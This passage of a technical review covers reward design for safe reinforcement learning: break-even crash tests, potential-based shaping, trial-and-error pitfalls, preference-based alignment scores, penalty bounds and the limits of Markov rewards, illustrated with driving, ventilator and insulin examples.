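The two published rewards that had passed the crash-or-parked comparison did badly here. The stricter one, from LeTS-Drive, breaks even at 1.02 km per crash, and a reward for crossing junctions breaks even at 0.11 km. (Knox and colleagues print a crash return of −515.71 for LeTS-Drive, but their formula gives about −2,342, which is the figure that produces their published result.) For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk 16- to 17-year-olds in the United States have police-recorded collisions.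 Even under the LeTS-Drive reward, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as these teenagers and still break even. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than theirs.

The comparison is a little unfair, since police records miss minor collisions and the two tasks are trips of 40 and 20 metres through difficult spots. Counting trips instead of kilometres avoids the second problem, but the rewards still look bad. The LeTS-Drive reward breaks even at 25 completed trips per crash, and the junction reward at five.

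The result for the junction reward also depends on the task's time limit. This reward deducts 0.01 every 0.2 seconds, and Knox and colleagues ended the parked run at the 20-second limit, for a return of −1. The same task has a 60-second limit at junctions with a blocked view. Changing only the limit to 60 seconds lowers the parked return to −3, and the reward then breaks even at fewer than two completed trips per crash.

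The test works wherever a controller can choose between a safe default and a gamble. In the three-step ventilator example, *Wait* is the default, worth −1.9. With the penalty for reintubation at 4, *Early* is worth −1 if the patient copes and −5.05 if staff have to put the tube back. The two choices have equal expected value when the patient's chance of coping is 0.778, so this reward favours early extubation as long as no more than 22% of patients need a second intubation. Raising the penalty to 5 lowers the limit to 18.5%. The failure rate in the example is 20%, so the higher penalty changes the better choice from *Early* to *Wait*. A clinician who can't say whether the penalty should be 4 or 5 may well have a view on whether a 22% risk of reintubation is worth one step less on the ventilator.

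Someone still has to decide which risk is acceptable. Knox and colleagues get rough bounds from the law, which allows 16-year-olds to drive sober but not drunk. They also suggest expressing every term in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a 10 km trip is worth $10 to its passenger, and deaths are the only harm counted, the total reward is zero at about one death per 1.16 million trips.

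### The objection that the car will never move

A learner crashes often at first, so with the crash return of −10 million from the last row of the table, it may settle on staying parked because that has the highest return. In the 10 km example, a half-trained policy that crashes on one trip in 1,000 has an average return of about −9,900, compared with 0 for staying parked. Knox and colleagues accept that the learner would be correct to stay parked, since its driving is not yet safe enough, but it then gathers no experience that could improve its driving.

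They reply that the designer should change how training starts and leave the true reward alone. One way is to begin with a policy that already drives well. Another is to start with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. With a crash return of −10,000, the half-trained policy averages about +90, so it keeps driving and learning. A penalty fixed at that level would be too lenient once the car drives better. When the penalty reaches its true value, the best policy is again the best one for the true reward.

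The reply is reasonable, but Knox and colleagues did not test it. They leave it to future work to show that a learner can cope with a reward that passes their checks. The glucose controllers of Fox and colleagues did learn from scratch with a penalty of 100,000, though an insulin pump has no safe equivalent of staying parked. A penalty that passes the indifference test also doesn't guarantee that the best policy is safe. That guarantee requires a bound based on how the environment behaves.

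### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Designers add shaping because the outcomes they care about come late. A driver who gets a reward only on arrival may never reach it by trial and error. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a form of shaping that can give earlier feedback without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a *potential*, that gives a number to every state, and adds the following reward to each step from a state s to a state s′:

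$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a run without end, the additions nearly all cancel. The step into a state adds its potential and the step out subtracts it again, with the same discount. Only the potential of the starting state is left:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so shaping changes every policy's value by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Teaching notes from Stanford prove the result for individual decisions. Shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in a state s by Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change.

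A car might leave the centre of its lane to avoid a pedestrian, stay off-centre for one more step and then return. With γ = 0.9, a plain penalty of 1 for each step that ends off-centre adds up to 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. If Φ is instead set to 0 in the centre and −1 off-centre, the car gets −0.9 for moving out, 0.1 for staying out and 1 for moving back. With discounting, the total is −0.9 + 0.09 + 0.81 = 0. The learner still gets an immediate signal when it drifts, but avoiding the pedestrian carries no net penalty. A progress reward defined the same way gives no net reward for driving in circles, because the car loses on one half of the circle what it gains on the other.

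In runs that end, the potential of the last state doesn't cancel. If Φ is the distance covered and γ = 1, a car that crashes halfway keeps half the progress reward, which brings back the fault in the crash-or-parked comparison. Setting the potential to zero at every ending, including a crash, removes this fault.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that potential-based shaping is the only form of added reward guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, unless the designer knows more about the environment. If the original reward penalises a crash too lightly, this shaping preserves that error.

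### Four checks that only warn

| Check | What to look for | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Missing outcome | Something people care about, such as passenger comfort, that no term measures | Add a term for it |
| Redundant terms | Two terms that measure the same outcome | Separate them so that each outcome counts once |
| Trial-and-error design | Edits to the reward made because a learner then performed better | Use observed behaviour only to improve the measurement of outcomes, or to tune separate shaping |
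| Incomplete description | A write-up that omits the reward, the conditions for ending a run, the discount factor or the length of a step | Write all of it down, with reasons |

A missing term or an overlap between terms doesn't prove that the reward is wrong. The outcome without a term may hardly matter in the task, and overlap can be hard to remove. For example, a collision penalty and a repair charge both count damage to the car, but the penalty also covers injuries and the charge also covers wear, so deleting either would leave injuries or wear uncounted.

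Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied in detail described its task thoroughly. In the junction example, for instance, a reader who doesn't know the time limit can't work out how many crashes the reward allows. All eight research teams that explained how they designed their rewards used trial and error, editing the formula after watching a trained controller.

### What trial and error does to a reward

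*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 specialists, 92% of whom had used trial and error to design their latest reward function. Booth and colleagues studied the consequences in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function here is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

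They trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by the agents' total true score during training. Then they changed one training setting and ranked the functions again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07, and no change of discount factor or learning rate gave more than 0.12. In a comparison of four learning algorithms on 107 reward functions, tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward function produced a total score of about 232,000 with one algorithm and 107 with another.

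These scores measure how well a reward trains an agent, not whether the policy that maximizes it is the right one. Designers see the same thing when they tune a reward by trial and error. A reward that seems to work may suit only the algorithm and settings used in those trials. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train for longer once they have settled on a reward, which would mean the final controller learns under conditions in which nobody has tested the reward.

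Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people an hour to design a reward for the same task. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the final rewards had a best policy that also maximised the true score, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners. Of the 22 people who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the adjacent layout, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. Nearly everyone (97%) added shaping, although the available algorithms could learn without it.

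Most participants (83%) graded each situation by how good it seemed. The most common mistake was to do this without adding up the rewards over a run. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks sensible on its own, because the agent collects 0.3 on every step without risking the walk to the food. Comparing the return of a run spent drinking with that of a run that includes meals could have exposed the problem before training.

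The participants were less experienced than the paper's term "expert" suggests. Passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify, and seven were undergraduates. The task was a single small grid with a known true score. On a hospital ward or a road, there is no such score to check against, so mistakes are probably harder to notice.

### Comparing a reward's ranking with a person's

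People often find it easier to say which of two runs is better than to choose a weight, so *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) sets the weights from preferences between runs. It first derives the reward terms from outcomes that the designer has stated, choosing a low-cost set that covers them without redundancy. Each preference then rules out some of the possible weights. In the ventilator example, a clinician who prefers *Wait* to *Early* rules out every reintubation penalty below 4.56 times the penalty for a step on the ventilator.

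Preferences can also test a reward that already exists. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of runs, or of gambles between runs, and the designer ranks the same set by average return. The coefficient is Kendall's tau with a correction for ties:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

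P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's.

In the paper's car example, a successful drive is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A policy that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an average return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably prefer to stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

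Only the disputed pair tests how much risk the reward allows, but the coefficient gives every pair equal weight. With 12 items there are 66 pairs, so a single disagreement would still leave the coefficient at 0.97. A designer should therefore check which pairs are in dispute as well as the score.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient if the runs in each pair start from the same state or the same mix of states. Multiplying every reward by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change it either. Without these properties, two versions of a reward that rank all policies identically could get different scores. The proofs assume that runs never end. When runs can end early, as in the glucose simulator, adding a constant can change how they are ranked and so change the coefficient.

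In a user study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for the grid world with food and water. They could see an expert's ranking of 12 runs. In some rounds they could also see the coefficient, either alone or with a chart of the two rankings.

| Information shown | Better reward chosen | Workload (scale of 1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| With the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
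| With the coefficient and the chart | 95% | 1.83 |

Without the coefficient, 55% of the participants did no better than guessing. They also took longer on average, but the differences were not statistically significant, and the times did not include the work of ranking the runs.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient under favourable conditions. They used the task's true score both to produce the "expert" ranking and to decide which reward was better. A real clinician's ranking would contain errors and gaps. The differences between the rewards were also large. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward ended with an average score below 2, compared with about 30 to 52 for the better one. The results show that practitioners struggle to read a reward function unaided, and that a summary of an accurate ranking helps. A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient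 in Two Acts* (2026), extends the idea from tuning rewards to learning them.

### Runs that nobody thought to rank

The coefficient depends on which runs the person sees. If the car example leaves out the gamble and includes only the successful drive, the parked car and the crash, both rankings put the three runs in the same order. The coefficient is then a perfect 1, even though a car that crashes on one drive in ten is still acceptable under the reward function.

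Muslimani and colleagues recommend using different kinds of runs, because runs from a narrow range of situations can leave errors in other situations undetected. They took theirs from partly trained agents with low, medium and high scores. In the grid world, coefficients based on 12 runs had a correlation of 0.83 with those based on 1,200, and using 25 runs raised it to 0.93. But the 1,200 runs came from the same sort of agents, so this agreement is not evidence about behaviour that none of them showed.

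The crash-or-parked comparison has the same limit, because someone has to think of the crash. Booth and colleagues point to a 2021 method by He and Dragan that searches for environments in which a reward encourages the wrong behaviour and shows them to the designer. The designer then doesn't have to imagine every setting, but a person still has to recognise the behaviour as wrong. Someone who ranked runs from human drivers, or from the small networks in Pan and colleagues' merging task, would probably never have seen a car wait on the ramp indefinitely, so the speed reward could have matched their ranking well.

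## Building a reward whose best policy is safe

A designer who knows or can bound the system's dynamics can calculate a penalty that makes every unsafe policy score lower than a safe one, without foreseeing each dangerous run. For a car, it may be enough to know which states count as a crash and how long the car takes to stop.

### How large the penalty must be

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a state *irrecoverable* if no failure has happened yet but every sequence of actions leads to one. For example, a car may still be several metres from a pedestrian but going too fast to avoid hitting them. The controller keeps collecting ordinary reward until the failure, and discounting shrinks the delayed penalty, so the penalty must be large enough to make up for both.

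Thomas and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics, so an action taken in a given state always has the same result. Ordinary rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. A system that fails stays failed and loses C on every later step. Let H be the largest number of steps between an action that makes failure inevitable and the failure itself. Such an action can earn at most $r_{\max}$ for H steps, followed by −C forever, so its value is at most

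$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^H) - C\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}$$

A safe action leads to a state from which the controller can avoid failure forever. Even if it earns the lowest reward on every step, its value is at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. Every safe action therefore beats every unsafe one if the first value is below the second, which rearranges to

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

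(Thomas and colleagues count H from the irrecoverable state, not from the action that leads there, which leaves their bound one step short.)

The discount factor has a very large effect. With rewards between 0 and 1 and H = 50:

| | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Most that an unsafe run can earn before it fails | 39.5 | 9.9 |
| Weight of a loss 50 steps away | 0.605 | 0.0052 |
| C, charged on every step after failure | 0.65 | 193 |
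| The same penalty as a single charge at failure | 65 | 1,930 |

At γ = 0.9, the unsafe run earns less reward before it fails, but a loss 50 steps away counts for only half a percent of its full weight. The penalty has to be about 200 times as large to offset this discounting.

The last row matters because many simulators end the run at a failure, so the designer has to subtract the whole sum at once, which is C/(1 − γ). A designer who calculates C = 0.65 and subtracts only that at the crash sets the penalty 100 times too low.

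The bound can also test published penalties, such as the crash penalty in CIRL's speed-based driving reward (γ = 0.9 per tenth of a second). If the top speed is 60 km/h and the car needs three seconds to stop, H is 30. Ignoring the reward's smaller terms, the one-time penalty for a crash then has to exceed about 13,550, but CIRL sets it at 100.

The penalty of 100,000 that Fox and colleagues used for extreme blood glucose does much better. Between the two glucose limits, their reward ranges from about −402 to 0, so the bound requires a one-time penalty above 40,200/0.99^H. Their penalty is large enough if a fatal dose brings glucose to a limit within 90 five-minute steps (seven and a half hours). But their simulated patients eat at random times, which violates the bound's assumption of deterministic dynamics, so the bound doesn't rule out the failures that Fox and colleagues still observed.

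The designer often has only an imperfect model of the dynamics. Thomas and colleagues cover this case with a model that predicts a set of possible next states instead of one. The planner assumes the worst state in the set. If the set always contains the true next state, and some action still has a value of at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ under this worst-case assumption, then the action the planner prefers is safe. Far from the recorded data, the sets have to be large, and there may be no action that meets the condition.

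Thomas and colleagues' working algorithm departs from this theory. It averages over the predictions of several trained models, because taking the worst case was too cautious and harmed exploration. It also estimates the highest and lowest rewards from experience and uses a guessed value of 10 for H. In four simulated robot tasks, where failure meant falling over or touching the ground with the head, the algorithm earned competitive rewards with fewer failures than several other safe-learning methods. These results support using the formula to guide the choice of penalty, but the proof doesn't cover the controllers they trained.

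### When a larger penalty does no harm

The bound assumes the worst case for both runs, so a designer who follows it will usually set a larger penalty than necessary. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that the excess doesn't change the best policy. For runs that start in the *viability kernel*, the set of states from which a controller can avoid failure forever, the paper shows that there is a finite penalty p\* above which every best policy avoids failure and earns as much ordinary reward as any safe policy can.

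A safe policy never incurs the penalty, so raising the penalty lowers the value of runs that fail and leaves the value of safe runs unchanged. Once all the failing runs rank below the best safe one, raising it further can't change which policy is chosen.

For a system that moves in discrete steps, a sufficient value is

$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{out}} - R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]$$

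T is the longest time to failure from any state outside the viability kernel, and $R_U$ is the highest reward available in those states. $R_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward for an action that doesn't lead into the kernel, and $R_{\text{in}}$ is the lowest for one that does. $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value that the best safe policy has anywhere in the kernel. The agent receives this penalty only once. With rewards between 0 and 1, $V_{\min}$ = 0 and failure 50 steps after the fatal action (T = 49), the formula gives a penalty of about 66 at γ = 0.99 and 1,931 at γ = 0.9, almost the same as the bound from Thomas and colleagues.

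The proof needs deterministic dynamics, bounded rewards, a limit on the time to failure and a controller that is exactly optimal. It also treats failure as final, although Massiani and colleagues note that a larger penalty can cover systems that keep running after a failure. They leave open whether the result holds when a neural network approximates the policy or its value. In practice, a very large penalty can make exploration or numerical calculation harder, so they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best.

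Massiani and colleagues give the example of a robot on a shelf. It loses reward at a rate of 1 while it is on the shelf, until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the near edge, it gains reward at the same rate while it falls, then breaks on the ground. At the settings they plot, the penalty has to be about 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time and about 295 if it lasts five. They conclude that if one fatal event leads to another, the designer should penalise the earlier one. In the car example, that means penalising the car for entering a state in which it can no longer stop, if the designer can identify that state, as well as for the collision.

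Raising the discount factor doesn't always reduce the necessary penalty. If safe states carry negative rewards, as the shelf does, a discount factor close to 1 lowers the return of a long safe run, and the necessary penalty rises again. The same applies to the glucose reward.

Shaping can raise the necessary penalty too. In a second example, a thruster keeps a satellite from crashing or leaving radio range, with γ = 0.6. If the reward is 1 at the intended orbit and 0 everywhere else, any penalty above zero is enough. A denser reward gives 1 for any position near that orbit, whatever the speed. The penalty then has to be 111, because this reward also goes to a satellite passing through too fast to be saved. With a reward that penalises high speed and thruster use, the penalty has to be 136, because some states from which the satellite can still recover score badly.

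### The chain-walk and the Minmax penalty

Many systems are not deterministic, and sometimes no action can rule out failure. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, therefore define a safe policy as one that minimises the probability of failure, however much ordinary reward it gives up. They look for the smallest penalty that makes such a policy best.

Their example has four states. The agent starts in s₀ and should reach the goal s₃, which is accessible only from s₂. From s₀, action a₁ leads to s₂ with probability 1 − p and to the unsafe state s₁ with probability p. Action a₂ swaps these probabilities. From s₂, the agent reaches the goal with probability 1 − p on each step and otherwise stays in s₂. Every step gives an undiscounted reward of −1, and the run ends at s₁ or s₃.

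If p = 0, the route to the goal incurs a total penalty of 2. Entering the unsafe state s₁ incurs a penalty of only 1 if nothing extra is added, so the best policy goes straight there to end the run, just as an overdose can end a run in the glucose simulator. If the total penalty for entering s₁ is above 2, the best policy goes to the goal instead.

Slips make the safe route longer. The step into s₂ still carries a penalty of 1, and getting from there to the goal takes 1/(1 − p) steps on average. As long as p is below 0.5, a₁ is the safer action, and it is best when the penalty for entering s₁ is more than 1 + 1/(1 − p). At p = 0.25, this threshold is about 2.33, and a quarter of all runs with a₁ still end in the unsafe state, which is the lowest rate any policy can achieve.

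For environments in general, Nangue Tasse and colleagues propose a formula they call the *Minmax penalty*. It uses two properties of the environment. The *diameter* D is the longest expected time that any policy takes to end a run. The *controllability* K is a measure of how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of different policies, take the largest difference in their chances of avoiding failure from the same state; K is the smallest of these numbers over all pairs. The reward for entering an unsafe state must then be below

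$$\min\left\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{K}\right\}$$

In the chain-walk, rewards range from −1 to 0, D is 2 and K is 1 − 2p for p below 0.5.

| Slip probability p | Controllability K | Charge actually needed | Charge from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.11 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.33 | 4.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.67 | 10.0 |

The 2023 paper claims that its formula is exact, so that any smaller penalty produces an unsafe policy. The chain-walk is a counterexample, because at p = 0.25 a penalty of 3 is below the formula's 4 and still makes a₁ the best action. A later version, *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024), makes the weaker claim that diameter and controllability bound the right penalty. It adds that estimating that penalty accurately is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm stays fast as the problem grows.

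In practice, the group lets the agent set its own penalty during training. The agent tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state, and the penalty for entering an unsafe state is the difference between them. This leaves out K, which is 1 only in a deterministic environment where the agent can reach a safe goal. In a small grid with lava, the learned penalty was a good compromise between large penalties, which slowed learning, and small ones, which led the agent into the lava. In a harder simulation, where a robot had to reach a target without touching obstacles, the learned penalty led to far fewer collisions than three standard methods, two of which aimed for zero collisions, but it also earned lower returns. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), the group's most recent version, uses the same rule.

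### When every action carries some risk

A hypothetical ventilator example shows what minimising the probability of failure can mean. Suppose the risk of reintubation falls with each extra day on the ventilator but never reaches zero. Each day gives a reward of −1, with no discounting. Another day then raises the expected total reward if the penalty for reintubation multiplied by the fall in risk is greater than 1.

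| Day of extubation | Risk of reintubation | Best when the penalty is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | below 10 |
| 2 | 10% | 10 to 25 |
| 3 | 6% | 25 to 50 |
| 4 | 4% | 50 to 100 |
| 5 | 3% | above 100 |

In a deterministic system with a safe option, any penalty above the threshold leads to the same behaviour, but here each increase keeps the patient on the machine longer, until the risk can't fall any further. The Minmax formula gives a penalty of 5/0.01 = 500, which guarantees extubation on day 5. A clinician may well think that a fall in risk from 4% to 3% isn't worth another day of sedation and possible pneumonia. The penalty again sets the trade-off between risk and time on the machine, so the designer has to choose it by asking how much risk people would accept, as in the indifference test of Knox and colleagues.

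Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that their method produces very cautious policies and treats all failures as equally bad. They suggest smaller penalties for lesser harms, but this would remove the guarantee of the lowest possible risk.

A hospital might prefer to set a limit, such as a reintubation risk of at most 5%. Massiani and colleagues show that a penalty can't reliably enforce such a limit. In the table, the shortest average stay that meets it comes from extubating half the patients on day 3 and half on day 4. With a penalty below 50, the best policy never waits until day 4 and breaks the limit. With a penalty above 50, it never extubates on day 3 and keeps patients longer than the limit requires. At exactly 50, the two days tie, so mixtures that break the limit score as well as those that meet it. Few hospitals would want to assign patients at random, and if they rule that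 out, a penalty of 60 makes the right choice, day 4, the best policy. But the designer can know this only after working out the risks. The alternative is to keep the limit outside the reward, as a constraint.

### Rewards that steer towards permitted actions

Sometimes a designer can't put a number on a harm but can say which actions are acceptable in each state. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) look for the smallest change to an existing reward that leads a learner to adopt a policy that takes only acceptable actions in the states it can reach. They call such a policy admissible.

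Write R̄ for the original reward and R for the new one. The score ρ(π, R̄) is the value of a policy under the original reward, multiplied by 1 − γ so that it reads as an average per step. Since learners rarely find the exact optimum, Banihashem and colleagues consider all deterministic policies whose score under R is less than ε below the best. Call this set OPT(R). The problem is then

$$\min_{R}\;\max_{\pi \in \mathrm{OPT}(R)}\; \lVert \bar R - R\rVert_2 - \lambda\,\rho(\pi, \bar R) \qquad \text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{OPT}(R) \subseteq \Pi_{\text{permitted}}$$

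The first term is the size of the change, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to the individual rewards. The second term, weighted by λ, favours good performance on the original task. The maximum is taken over the near-optimal policies, so the designer prepares for the worst of them.

A solution exists whenever at least one policy is permitted, but finding the one with the smallest change to the reward is NP-hard. Thirty states with two permitted actions each already allow about a billion permitted policies, and the designer doesn't know in advance which of them needs the smallest change to become the best. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee a change within a certain factor of the smallest one, and that factor grows almost as quickly as the square root of the number of state-action pairs.

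Banihashem and colleagues therefore turn to a narrower problem, the *surrogate*. It picks one permitted policy and changes the reward until no policy that acts differently in the states the chosen one visits is near-optimal. The result always satisfies the original requirement. It can be worse than the best solution to the original problem, because the surrogate also penalises permitted alternatives, but only by a bounded amount. The surrogate is just as hard to solve in general, but it can be solved exactly when actions don't affect which state comes next.

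For example, suppose a car meets two kinds of junction equally often, whatever it does. At each it can drive through fast (reward 3), drive through slowly (reward 1) or stop (reward 0). At a junction with a blocked view, only driving slowly and stopping are permitted. Each junction type accounts for half of the score, so if ε is 0.1, the chosen action has to lead by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

| Junction | Action | Permitted | Original reward | New reward |
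|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | Fast | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Clear view | Slow | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Clear view | Stop | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Blocked view | Fast | **No** | 3 | 1.9 |
| Blocked view | Slow | Yes | 1 | 2.1 |
| Blocked view | Stop | Yes | 0 | 0 |

At the clear junction, fast driving already leads by 2, so the designer changes nothing. At the blocked junction, the designer lowers the reward for fast driving by 1.1 and raises the reward for slow driving by 1.1. The size of this change is √(1.1² + 1.1²), or about 1.56. Lowering only the reward for fast driving would require a change of 2.2.

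If blocked junctions make up only 1% of the total, a learner can make large mistakes at them and still have an overall score within 0.1 of the best possible, so the necessary lead rises to 0.1/0.01 = 10. The new rewards at a blocked junction are then 8 for driving slowly and −2 for each of the other two actions. Many accidents happen in rare situations, where a small correction to the reward may have no effect on an imperfect learner.

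When actions do affect later states, Banihashem and colleagues use a local search. It starts from the permitted policy with the best original score and calculates how much the reward would have to change to make that policy clearly the best. It then forbids one of the policy's actions, finds the best remaining policy and switches to it if the overall objective improves. The search stops when no such step helps. They compared the search with three simpler ways of choosing a target policy in small grid worlds. The table gives the objective's value, where lower is better.

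| Grid world | Best policy overall (not permitted) | Best permitted policy | Policy picked for low cost | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay away from a cliff edge | 0.27 | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Avoid an action that an attacker could hijack | −2.04 | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Keep off the grass | −9.54 | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

The local search matched or beat the other permitted choices every time, but its policies don't always do the task well. In the first grid, the policy picked for low cost moves back and forth between two cells and never reaches the goal. In the second, the search steers the agent to a goal worth 5 when a permitted goal worth 10 exists, because doing so takes a smaller change to the reward.

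Keeping the change to the reward small matters if somebody has to pay the reward as a real incentive. A designer who is only editing a formula has no such reason to keep it small, and should raise λ to give much more weight to performance. If the designer also controls the learner, removing the forbidden actions from its options is simpler than changing the reward. The method needs a complete model with a finite list of states, which isn't available for a road or a patient.

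### Sets of policies that no reward can single out

Banihashem and colleagues only require every near-optimal policy to be permitted, so a reward that favours one permitted policy is enough. A designer may also want the reward to rank every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that this is sometimes impossible with *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current state and action (and possibly the next state).

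Suppose a pump should give a drug once a day, either in the morning or in the evening, and its state contains only the time of day. The value of a policy is then the sum of a morning part and an evening part. Adding up the parts gives

V(morning only) + V(evening only) = V(both) + V(neither)

The two acceptable policies can't both score higher than the two dangerous ones, because the two pairs have the same total score. If a reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, the double dose and the missed dose are optimal too. This is a version of a counterexample from Abel and colleagues, in which an agent has to choose each of two actions in exactly one of two states.

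The designer can still make "morning only" the single best policy, which would meet Banihashem and colleagues' requirement. But the same equation then ranks "evening only" last, below both the double dose and no dose. A learner that falls slightly short of the best policy will therefore end up with one of the dangerous policies rather than the other safe one.

Some sets are possible only under a looser standard. If the double dose is the only unacceptable policy, a reward can rank it below the other three, but it can't give those three equal value without making the double dose just as good. (Another type of counterexample, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also discusses, involves policies that differ only in a state they never reach. This has little bearing on safety.)

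Abel and colleagues also provide a test for whether a suitable reward exists, which a designer can run when the environment is finite and known. The test treats the reward for each state and action as an unknown. The value of any policy is then a sum of these unknowns, weighted by how often the policy visits each state, just as μ weights the features. Linear programming, a standard method for problems of this form, finds rewards that give all the acceptable policies equal value and put them above the rest by the largest possible margin. The program only has to check policies that differ from an acceptable one by a single action. If the largest margin is zero, no suitable reward exists.

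They ran this test on random sets of policies in environments with a handful of states and actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the policies within a set differed more. Random sets are weak evidence of how often this happens with tasks people care about, but the pump example shows that it can happen with an ordinary instruction.

The simplest repair for the pump is to add "already dosed today" to the state, so that the reward can penalise a second dose directly. Reward machines apply the same idea by giving the reward function a small memory of past events. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines can express a ranking of policies that no Markov reward can. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, can also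 express such a ranking, but it cannot express another ranking that Markov rewards can.

The designer can also use several rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several reward signals together can characterise any set of deterministic policies. For the pump, one signal could set a minimum of one dose a day and another a maximum of one.

All of these methods still require knowledge of the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. Two wards whose patients respond differently to the same treatment could therefore need different reward functions, even if their clinicians agree on which policies are acceptable.

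## Computing the set of admissible rewards from past records

A hospital has records of what its clinicians did, but rarely a complete model of how its patients respond to treatment. Prasad and colleagues designed their 2020 method for this situation. The designer proposes weights for the reward features, and the method tests the weights against the records. If they fail, it looks for the closest weights that pass.

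If the best policy for a proposed reward treats patients very differently from the clinicians in the records, the designer may have discovered a better treatment or left an important constraint out of the reward. Prasad and colleagues think the omission is more likely, because the records come from trained people pursuing reasonable aims. The method depends on this assumption, which seems right for most first drafts of a reward. For example, most of the rewards that Knox and colleagues tested ranked a crash above staying parked, though no experienced driver would make that choice. The assumption is weaker where a whole profession has the same bad habit, because a correct reward would then disagree with the records too.

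### Rewards that fit an expert's behaviour

The idea of checking a reward against an expert comes from Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance*. They assume that the expert's policy comes within ε of the best possible value under the true reward. Weights w are then consistent with the expert if

$$w \cdot \mu_E \;\ge\; w \cdot \mu - \varepsilon \quad \text{for the } \mu \text{ of every policy,}$$

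where $\mu_E$ holds the expert's feature expectations. Many different weights usually pass. Huang and colleagues don't try to work out which are the true ones. They look for the policy whose worst value across all consistent rewards is as high as possible.

In their example, an agent can take a top route or a bottom route, and there are two candidate rewards.

| Route | Value under w₁ | Value under w₂ | Worst case |
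|---|---|---|---|
| Top (the expert's choice) | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Bottom | 90 | 90 | **90** |

With ε = 25, both rewards are consistent, because the expert never falls more than 20 short of the best route. The expert didn't take the bottom route, but the method picks it because it guarantees 90.

This makes the agent cautious about anything the expert never encountered. In one experiment, the expert crossed a small grid with four types of terrain, and the agent then had to cross a larger grid with a fifth type. The expert's behaviour did not constrain the weight on the fifth type, so the worst case always included a heavy loss there, and the learned policy avoided that terrain completely. Adding experts can reduce this caution. In a pole-balancing task with two marked zones, an agent that learned from an expert who had encountered only the blue zone avoided both. When Huang and colleagues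 added a second expert, who had crossed the yellow zone without harm, the agent moved into that zone.

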